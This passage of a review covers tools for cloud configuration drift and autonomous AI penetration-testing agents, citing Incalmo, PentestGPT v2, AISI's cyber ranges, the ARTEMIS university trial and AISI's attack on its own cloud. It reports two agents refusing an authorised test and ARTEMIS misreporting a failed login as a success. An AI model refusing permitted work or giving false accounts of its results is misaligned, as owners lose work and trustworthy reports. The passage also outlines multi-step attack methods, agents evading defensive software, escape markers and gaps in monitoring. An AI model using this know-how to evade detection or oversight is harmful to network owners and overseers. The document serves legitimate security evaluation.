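The results are weaker evidence about faulty tools than the headline figures suggest. Breaking a tool barely affected the single agent, and RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones. Abuzakuk and colleagues noticed a similar oddity in the single agent's detection scores, and suggest that an empty log led it to use the metrics, which are shorter and clearer.

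AIOpsLab also covers general operational faults, not attacks, so the scores don't show how well RIVA would find a change that helps an attacker. The RIVA paper describes the benchmark as too restrictive and calls for one that resembles real infrastructure-as-code deployments. Even in the best result, about half the tasks went unsolved, which is too many for an unattended security monitor. Checking a property in two different ways is still a good idea, and a conventional monitor could do it without a language model.

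### Bringing changes back into the code

If the owner wants to keep a manual change, someone has to add it to the code, or the next deployment may undo it. Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, uses a language model to write that code. NSync starts from the cloud's event log, which covers changes made by any route, including the creation of resources that Terraform has no record of.

NSync first discards repeated attempts and events that only read information. A model labels each remaining event as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and ordinary rules reduce the list to its lasting effects. An agent drafts a change to the code, and a read-only tool shows which resources still differ. The agent revises the draft until none do, never trying it out on the live system. It also reviews its edits periodically and saves lessons from successful repairs for future use.

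The test used 372 cases of drift across five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. In each case, Yang and colleagues knew what the corrected code should produce. NSync got 80% of cases right on the first attempt, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With three attempts, NSync was right at least once in 97% of cases, and the general-purpose agent in 71%.

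The tool that lists the remaining differences contributed most. On one project, removing it lowered the three-attempt score from 98% to 60%. The general-purpose agent relied on Terraform's plan, which treats the old code as correct, and sometimes concluded that it should undo the manual change.

The first-attempt score matters more in practice, because an owner with three drafts still has to work out which is right. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but they wouldn't remove the main security problem, which is that NSync is designed to keep every change. It would add the supplier's firewall rule, which allows access from the whole internet, to the baseline, and the drift monitor would then stop flagging it. Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reversing a change to future work. Until a tool can make that choice reliably, a person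 should approve any draft that widens access.

The step that reduces the log to lasting effects is also unsuitable for a security investigation. If somebody attaches a disk of customer records to a test server on Friday and detaches it on Monday, the step removes both events. The code needs no update, but the security team would want to know that the disk had been attached.

### What the comparison cannot find

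A system can match its baseline exactly and still be easy to attack. HashiCorp's tutorial on drift unintentionally illustrates this. Its original code allows remote login to a server from any address on the internet. The manual change removes that access and opens port 8080 instead. By the end, the reader has added the new port to the code and restored remote login, so both are open to everyone and no drift remains. This does no harm on a practice server that the reader then deletes, but the same procedure would leave a real server exposed with no drift to detect.

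*Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2023) scanned 812 open-source Terraform projects for recommended security settings. Projects followed the advice on restricting access most often and the advice on encrypting stored data least often. Companies may be more careful with their private code, but a scanner can check any baseline for insecure settings before a drift monitor starts to enforce it. Searching a running system for weaknesses doesn't depend on the baseline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used AI models in this way to find a flaw in its own cloud that let attackers impersonate other users.

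The comparison also covers only what the baseline describes. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* notes that Terraform won't detect a program that somebody has installed on a virtual machine. Listing everything in the cloud account won't reveal the program either, because installing it doesn't change the machine's cloud settings. The owner needs a separate monitor inside the machine.

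Settings that look harmless individually can also combine into an attack path. In an example from *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a publicly readable storage folder holds a settings file that contains an access key. The key opens a test account, which has permission to read the live system's secrets. If two of these settings came from separate changes months apart, a monitor that rates each change alone could give both a low priority.

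Software needs information about the surrounding system to rate a change properly. *JAF* (2026), which describes a system for sorting cloud misconfigurations, lists what an assessment should include: whether the software needs the risky setting, which defences are already in place, and what an attacker could reach from there and under whose identity. Google Cloud sells a service that simulates attacks on a model of the customer's cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Toxic combinations and chokepoints overview*, the service looks for "toxic combinations", groups of issues that together open a path to something valuable, and for chokepoints, where several paths meet and one repair can close them all.

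These simulations run on a schedule rather than in response to changes. According to Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths*, they run about every six hours, and at least once a day in large organisations. A drift monitor could trigger a real attack sooner, starting at the changed resource. The agent would then need permission to go beyond that resource, because the rest of the attack path may consist of settings that haven't changed in years.

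## How attacking agents plan and carry out a test

An attacking agent begins with a goal, a scope and a starting point, and has to find out everything else during the test.

### One agent's cycle

The agent works in a loop. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three components. A planner identifies the possible actions and picks the most worthwhile one. An executor turns that choice into commands and runs them, and a perceptor converts the output into a form the planner can use. One model can do all three jobs, or the designers can give some of them to ordinary software.

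In the case of the supplier's firewall rule, the agent may at first know only the exposed server's address. It scans the server, finds a remote-login service, and adds the service and its version to a record of the network. It then considers possible next steps, such as looking for known flaws in that version or trying a password that the owner supplied for the test. It picks one within the scope, and a tool carries it out. A command can finish without an error and still achieve nothing, so the agent then checks for evidence of success, such as the name of the account it now controls. If the login worked, the agent starts its next turn from inside the server.

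The simplest design keeps the record in the model's context, the text the model reads before each reply. Long tests fill the context quickly. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent issued 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens, or word fragments. One command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. The system in that paper therefore stores machines, services, passwords and open sessions in a database outside the model, and gives the model only the entries relevant to the current step.

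### What a swarm adds, and what it costs

A swarm is a group of agents working on the same test, usually led by a planner. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an open-source system whose planner directs three specialist agents: a researcher that looks up known weaknesses, a developer that works out attack strategies, and an executor that runs the commands in isolated containers.

Specialist agents can also work in parallel. The system in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) has 446 written skill descriptions, each covering one class of weakness and the conditions an attack on it requires. Ordinary software first discards the skills whose conditions the target doesn't meet. A model chooses among the rest, and agents with the chosen skills run at the same time, using a shared record of the target. Separate checkers, including 27 fixed programs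 for particular types of weakness, then decide whether the evidence supports each claim. Separate checking is useful because a model that judges its own work may repeat the error that produced the claim.

Coordinating several agents has drawbacks, although direct measurements of them are hard to find. Each agent has to read instructions and part of the shared record, so the owner pays for the model to process much of the same text several times. Agents can also interfere with each other. If five agents each try three passwords on the same account, the account receives fifteen attempts and may lock. One agent may also crash a service that another is using.

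The evidence that swarms attack better than single agents is weak. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested several systems, all using GPT-4o, on the same 12 vulnerable web systems. VulnBot, a swarm with a planner and specialists, completed 6% of its attacks. A fixed sequence of calls to the model, with no coordination, completed 31%. Deng and colleagues built a single agent that also beat the two swarms they compared it with, but it had better tools and a better planning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swarm. They argue that dividing roles mainly made up for older models' difficulty in following long instructions.

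By contrast, Frydman and colleagues' repair agents did much better as a team. A swarm probably helps most when the work splits into independent parts, such as testing fifty separate applications. It helps less on a single long attack path, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

### Scripts, planners and language models

A scripted emulator is the easiest attacker to replay after a repair, but it fails when the target differs from what the script's author expected. Yang and colleagues tested Nuclei, a template-based scanner, on 12 systems. It succeeded every time on one system, where a template matched the weakness, but its overall success rate was 11%.

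A classical planner, the kind used in the later version of Caldera, can find a route to the goal whenever the actions described to it can be combined to form a route. Its main limitation is that it treats uncertain results as known. Some researchers have tried planners that use probabilities instead, but the probabilities are hard to estimate for a real network. Others have trained planners by reinforcement learning. According to *APT-Agent* (2026), these planners depend heavily on how realistic the simulation is.

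Language-model agents can respond to the unexpected, but they behave less consistently. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 4.5. In one session it scanned every port on the target, in another only the 1,000 most common, and in a third a list it chose itself. This is a problem for an owner who tests every week, because when the agent finds nothing, the system may be sound or the agent may have looked in fewer places than last time.

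| | Scripted emulator | Classical planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same commands every time | The same plan from the same facts, if the planner has no random element | The route can differ on every run |
| Adaptability | Only what the author anticipated | New combinations of described actions | New combinations and new commands |
| Risk to production | The owner can review every command beforehand | The owner can review every action, but not every possible order | The agent may write commands that nobody has reviewed |

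The last row is an inference from the designs, because these experiments used practice systems and didn't measure damage to live ones.

Wang and colleagues combined the approaches in CheckMate, in which a classical planner lists the possible actions and a language model picks one and carries it out. If the action's result could not be known in advance, the model translates the output into facts, and the planner plans again. On 120 deliberately vulnerable applications, 88% of CheckMate's attempts gained command-line access to the target. On 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could complete, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and under 8 minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time.

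CheckMate was also more consistent than Claude Code. When Wang and colleagues ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded on all three runs for only 75% of tasks. In one case, CheckMate needed 3 steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code's first network scan failed because it lacked administrator rights. Instead of repeating the scan with those rights, it wrote its own scanners, and later it kept switching between half-finished attacks. The targets were mostly single applications, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that cross a network.

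### Incalmo

Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built Incalmo for attacks that cross a network. They began by studying why earlier systems failed. The best of these gave a model a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the model's actions were irrelevant to any successful attack path. The model also made mistakes in relevant steps, and one faulty step can prevent a test from finding any of the weaknesses beyond it.

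In Incalmo, the planning model writes short programs instead of attack commands. These programs call five high-level tasks: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. "Task agents" carry out the tasks with established security tools and a library of known attacks. In the standard version, the task agents are ordinary programs, and the planner is the only language model.

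Three services support them. One keeps a database of everything the system has learned about the network, and another uses that database to work out possible attack paths. The third maintains a reliable connection to each compromised machine, so the system doesn't have to break in again for every command.

One test network imitated that of Equifax, the US credit-reporting company from which attackers stole data in 2017. The planning model first ordered a scan of the outer network and took over a web server, but could get no further from there. It then took over a second web server, found login details there in plain text, and used them to reach the databases. A task agent worked out how to copy the data out through the web server. Incalmo got data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

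The full benchmark has 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The attacker's goal is to copy important data in 10 of them and to gain full control of key machines in the other 30. Singer and colleagues gave each system five attempts per network, each limited to 75 minutes. Incalmo reached a target asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier system, using the same model, did so in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. At that price, a weekly test would cost less than $800 a year, excluding staff time.

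The measure of success is lenient, because a system only has to reach one asset in one of the five attempts. A system that succeeded on only 20% of attempts would be counted as successful on about 67% of networks, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. But leniency doesn't explain much of Incalmo's lead, because Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks. Even with the five attempts combined, however, it reached every target asset in only 9 networks and at least half of the assets in 21. Sometimes the model stopped after reaching one asset, although the attack-path service could have shown it more. An owner who wants to know all the ways in can't treat one successful run as a complete test.

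Singer and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo on 10 of the networks to see what mattered:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Try ten different planning models | Success in 6 to 9 of the 10 networks |
| Replace the five high-level tasks with 19 low-level actions | No success in any network, with any of the ten models |
| Stop the planning model from consulting the database and attack-path service | Success in 1 to 5 fewer networks, depending on the model |
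| Have a language model carry out all five tasks (tried on 3 networks) | No success |

The second row is the most informative. The version with low-level actions failed everywhere, even though it had attacks ready to use, as Incalmo did. Incalmo's library of working attacks therefore probably doesn't fully explain its advantage over the earlier system, which had to write its own. The high-level tasks seem to have helped by leaving the model fewer decisions to make and fewer chances to go wrong.

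The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less of this support. The last test is especially uncertain because it used an older model, Sonnet 3.5, and allowed only ten interactions per task. Incalmo also had an important advantage over a real attacker because no defenders tried to stop it. It used only known weaknesses. In the three networks where it failed, it needed to scan again from inside, but the planning model didn't seem to account for the different machines that a scan from a new position could reveal.

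### Why success at single steps does not carry over

IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* describes a survey published in November 2026 in which 98% of professional testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it extend a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. The survey came from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, and it measured testers' opinions, not the AI's performance.

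Research gives some support to this caution. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies. Agents often managed separate stages of an attack but lost track of passwords, sessions and network routes between stages. For instance, an agent might find a password on one server and try it many steps later on the wrong machine or after it has expired. The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to such outdated information. Agents also took plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked, recovered badly from failures, and passed their mistakes on to other agents.

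PentestEval's 31% success rate is weaker evidence than it appears for the reviewers' claim that skill at single stages doesn't carry over to a full test, because the models were also poor at the single stages. Across the nine models Yang and colleagues tested, only 26% of the exploits achieved their purpose. When choosing which weakness to attack next, the models scored 0.25 for agreement with human experts, where 1 is perfect. Ranking the weaknesses by standard severity scores did almost as well, at 0.245.

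A second experiment shows more clearly how early mistakes affect the rest of an attack. Yang and colleagues took the fixed sequence that had succeeded 31% of the time and replaced some of its intermediate results with the experts' answers. A correct list of possible weaknesses raised success to 50%. Correctly removing those that didn't apply to the target raised it to 53%, and correct choices about what to attack next raised it to 67%. The remaining failures came from exploits that didn't work.

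The models tended to judge each weakness separately and ignore what had to come first. On one system, an attacker had to log in as an administrator before using a more serious flaw, but GPT-4o missed this dependency. When the researchers told the models the aim of each step, the agreement score doubled to 0.50.

PentestEval's end-to-end tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Later models have done much better on other benchmarks, so PentestEval's low success rates don't establish a limit on what current agents can do.

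### How errors compound

Even a reliable agent can fail at a long attack. Suppose an attack path has 32 steps, all of which must work, and the agent completes each with a probability of 0.95. If it can't recover from a failure, its chance of completing the path is 0.95³², or about 19%.

Recovering from failures raises the chance of success considerably. If an attempt at a step works with probability s, and the agent notices a failure and retries once with probability d, the step succeeds with probability s + (1 − s)·d·s.

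| Chance that an attempt works | Failures noticed and retried | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 19% |
| 99% | None | 72% |
| 95% | Half | 43% |
| 95% | All | 92% |

An agent that notices every failure and retries once does better than one that makes a fifth as many errors but never recovers. Mistaking plausible output for proof is therefore very damaging, because the agent does not retry and records a false fact that may spoil later steps.

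The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But retrying an expired password won't help, so the agent must update its record or find another path, which real networks may offer. With two independent paths of 32 steps each, an agent that never recovers from a failed step would still have a 35% chance of completing at least one path.

### Missing tools and poor planning

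Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems, and sorted the causes into two groups. In 42% of the runs, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one incorrectly or misread its output (Type A). In the other 58%, the agent had adequate tools but planned badly or lost track of what it knew (Type B). Some agents forgot passwords they had found. Others committed too early to one route, or kept gathering information and never attacked.

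The mix of failures depends on the length of the attack. On a set of web challenges that typically took one to three steps, 68% of failures were Type A. On a simulated company network of five machines, where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% were Type B. Better tools help with Type A failures but do much less for long attacks. Giving one system the missing documentation raised its score on the web challenges from 27% to 38%.

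Deng and colleagues blame Type B failures on the agents' inability to estimate how difficult a route will be. Their system, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty score for each route:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Here H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other routes. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the fraction of the model's context already in use, and S is the success rate so far on that route. The agent gathers more information when the route's score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model decides which to do. The system abandons a route that still scores above 0.8 after more than three actions.

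Suppose the agent has confirmed that a password works, with H = 0.2, E = 1, C = 0.2 and S = 0.75. The score is 0.15, so it attacks. A speculative route that has already failed several times might have H = 0.9, E = 0.3, C = 0.6 and S = 0.2. Its score is 0.76, so the agent looks for better evidence first. The formula uses only relative values because, in a pilot study, the estimates of remaining steps were wrong by about four steps on average but ranked the routes fairly well.

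Adding difficulty estimates cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged, which supports the diagnosis. PentestGPT v2, which also includes other improvements, completed up to 91% of the web challenges, compared with 61% for the best earlier system. It also took over four of the five machines on the company network.

Better models alone had less effect on the long attacks. The four earlier systems in the final comparison completed 27% to 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o. Their best scores rose to between 51% and 61% with the newest models Deng and colleagues tried, from late 2025. But none of the four took over more than two machines on the company network.

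## What agents have found in simulated and real networks

Much of the evidence about attacking agents comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run models from 2024 onwards on its ranges, so its results show how fast the agents have improved. Fewer researchers have tested agents on networks that people use, but those tests are a better guide to what owners would learn from testing their own networks.

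### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates a small company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to controlling all of it. Experts planted a chain of weaknesses, so there is always a route to full control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, while an earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates machinery.

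AISI gives each run a token budget, which limits how long the model can work. The earlier paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a ceiling. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added roughly the same number of steps. A network's owner can pay for more tokens to get a deeper test from the same agent, but each extra step costs more than the last. A run of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

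| Model | Token budget per run | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 steps on average, all 32 in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | All 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs |
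| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | All 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs |

The first full completions came in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Three of the ten runs finished all 32 steps. The average across all ten was 22 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A network owner who ran this agent once might have seen it take over the whole network or stop a little past halfway.

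AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first. Ten runs are too few to prove that it was better at this range, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The change on Cooling Tower is more informative. The later checkpoint completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first Mythos Preview checkpoint never finished it and models up to February 2026 had averaged at most 1.4 of its seven steps. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

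Models tend to stall at particular points on the ranges. AISI can't tell from the number of completed steps whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan.

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so the range was no longer a good way to compare the best models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had, for an estimated $46 a run. Its open weights are useful to an owner who doesn't want to send details of the company's weaknesses to an outside model provider.

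Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes a network with stronger security and no planted route for attackers. Its builders did not know whether anyone could break in.

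The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each runs Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

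The agent started on its own machine with a network connection but no password. Its goal was to take control of the research section's Windows systems by obtaining the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with an infrastructure fault cutting short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones on average, never succeeded.

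GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

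A mistake in the range made the task easier than AISI intended. The models were supposed to break into outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach the protected services directly. Continuous validation should catch this sort of error, which the builders had missed in a network they designed themselves. The error also means that the runs provide little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

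The range differed from a well-run company network in other ways. AISI had switched off some Windows protections for stored login secrets because they worked poorly on simulated machines. The software lacked the latest security updates, and no security team was monitoring the network. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

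AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. The public versions might refuse some of the work an owner gives them.

### Ranges that fight back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests of AI agents attacking networks with and without AI defenders. Without a defender, the attackers' success rates were between 41% and 100%, depending on the model and the cyber range. With a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6, the attackers took over none of the roughly 15 machines on a simulated military network in 48 minutes. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, the defender tripled the time the attackers needed and cut the number of machines they took over by 45%.

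These results date from April 2026, and both attackers and defenders can now use better models. However, an agent may become much better at moving through an unmonitored network without becoming better at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the company's network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for the older model.

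In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges for comparing models, agents altered their attack code to get past defensive software on individual machines. They also found weaknesses that the designers hadn't included in the benchmark.

### The ARTEMIS trial

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had agents and people test the same real network, which belonged to the computer science department of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, seven of them open to the internet. Most of the machines ran Unix-like systems. The university scanned for weaknesses every month and set deadlines for repairs.

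The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. Every participant got a student-level account and an identical virtual machine. The agents used the same kind of machine, and researchers watched them at all times in case they had to stop one.

Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model keeps a task list and creates sub-agents with instructions written for each task. When a scan finds something interesting, ARTEMIS sends a sub-agent to investigate while the rest of the work continues. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding and discards duplicates. To work for longer than one model's context allows, ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears the context and resumes.

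The trial included two versions, one that used GPT-5 throughout and another that rotated among several supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten, to match the human testers.

### How the testers scored

Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. With D for the difficulty of detecting the weakness, E for the difficulty of exploiting it and W for its severity, the points were:

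exploited: D + E + W

only verified: D − 0.2E + W

W was 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. If a high-severity weakness had D = 4 and E = 5, a tester who exploited it would get 14 points, and one who only confirmed that the conditions for an attack existed would get 8. The formula rewards difficult attacks more than ordinary penetration testing does, where an easy way in matters as much to the owner as a difficult one.

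| Tester | Place | Findings reported | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
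| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would have come second by severity alone and third by either complexity or the number of valid findings.

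The scaffold made a large difference. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, OpenAI's coding agent Codex 38.6 and the research agent CyAgent 19.4. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours. ARTEMIS and CyAgent had performed about equally well with GPT-5 on Cybench, a collection of short hacking puzzles, so a buyer who compared them only on puzzles would have missed the difference.

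Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal. Incalmo stalled early in exploring the network.

### What ARTEMIS missed, and what it cost

Of the 22 findings that the two versions of ARTEMIS reported, 15 were valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' 71. After a web server answered with a success code, ARTEMIS mistakenly reported that a default password worked. The server had only sent the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

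ARTEMIS had broader difficulty with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS examined the same page, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But its reliance on text commands also led it to a weakness the professionals all missed. An old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its management page. The professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

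Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed, to see whether it could exploit them. The hints ranged from detailed clues to just the machine's name. The agent found each weakness with at least one level of hint. The researchers conclude that its main problem was recognising promising leads, since it could usually carry out the attack once it knew where to look. They ran each level only once, so the details are uncertain. For one web weakness, the agent succeeded with the most and third-most detailed hints but failed with the second-most detailed.

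The trial's best-known figures are $60 an hour for a professional and $18 for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with the GPT-5 version and $66 with the second-placed one. For professionals paid $60 an hour, the same ten hours would cost about $87 per valid finding on average and $46 for the best of them. The agents' figures cover only model fees and leave out the people who supervised them, while $60 is roughly a US tester's salary and excludes an employer's other costs.

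The professionals together found 49 different weaknesses, most of which appeared in only one or two people's reports. Even the best professional had only 13 valid findings, about a quarter of that total. The 80% detection rate used earlier to illustrate an annual human test would be much too high for a ten-hour test of a large network. A real penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up leads and might change the ranking.

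The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the official start. With one run per agent and ten people, the difference between second and third place could easily be luck.

Models have improved a great deal since then. The better version of ARTEMIS ran its sub-agents on a predecessor of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In AISI's tests of separate hacking tasks, Sonnet 4.5 could reliably (80% of the time) complete only tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. In 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI expects each of those to take an expert at least eight hours. ARTEMIS would probably find more with current models. It is harder to predict how many false findings it would report, because these tests don't measure that.

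### AISI's attack on its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes two weeks of tests in which the models attacked a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but weaknesses found in it also applied to the live one. AISI assumed the attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and was trying to gain more permissions, steal login details or reach other researchers' data.

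AISI compared three methods:

| Method | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source code analysis | A coding agent reviewed the platform's code | The most findings rated high or critical, many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit |
| Automated probing | An agent attacked the running copy on its own | A hidden misconfiguration that gave access to other users' data |
| Human-led red teaming | A security researcher directed the agent and approved each action | The same misconfiguration |

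Reviewing the code was the quickest method to start but took the most staff time overall. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could tell which findings mattered. Sometimes a risky setting was deliberate, or another part of the code already protected against the danger. The agents working on the running system produced more conclusive results because they had to make their attacks succeed.

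The misconfiguration was in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could reach other people's work, without those people doing anything, through five steps that would each look harmless to a routine reviewer. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a normal review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole path for under £150 in tokens, and the entire project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes the engineers' time.

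AISI also checked what its two monitoring systems had detected. The basic commercial system raised no security alert about the autonomous agent. The more advanced one, which scans the cloud and has a sensor on each machine, flagged repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and some unexpected traffic, but it detected only part of the aggressive activity. The exercise exposed a gap in detection as well as a weakness in the platform, whereas a code review alone would have revealed only the weakness.

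This is stronger evidence of practical value than a range result, because nobody had planted the attack path and AISI had a real reason to close it. The conditions were still favourable, since AISI employs specialists in both AI and security and had the source code and engineers who could explain it. No human team attacked the same platform without AI, so it is unclear how much the models improved on what good testers would have found.

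### Why range results may not carry over

Incalmo reached a target in 37 of 40 laboratory networks but found nothing at the university. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks. The laboratory networks had at most 50 machines, all with weaknesses that Incalmo's builders had planned for, while the university had thousands of machines of many kinds. The university test was a single trial, so it doesn't prove that Incalmo would fail on every real network. But an agent that does well on a small test network may not cope with a large, untidy one.

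Failure is also easier to interpret on a range with a planted route. An agent that doesn't complete The Last Ones has failed at a task known to be possible, whereas on a real network there may have been nothing to find. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains how Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark addresses this problem. The benchmark uses real phones, databases, online services and networks with their defences in place and no planted flaws. Irregular estimates each target's difficulty beforehand, then leaves markers inside that a model could see only by getting past a defence. For instance, if a phone app's unique name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably escaped the limits of the phone's browser. An owner could use such markers to see how far a failed attack got.

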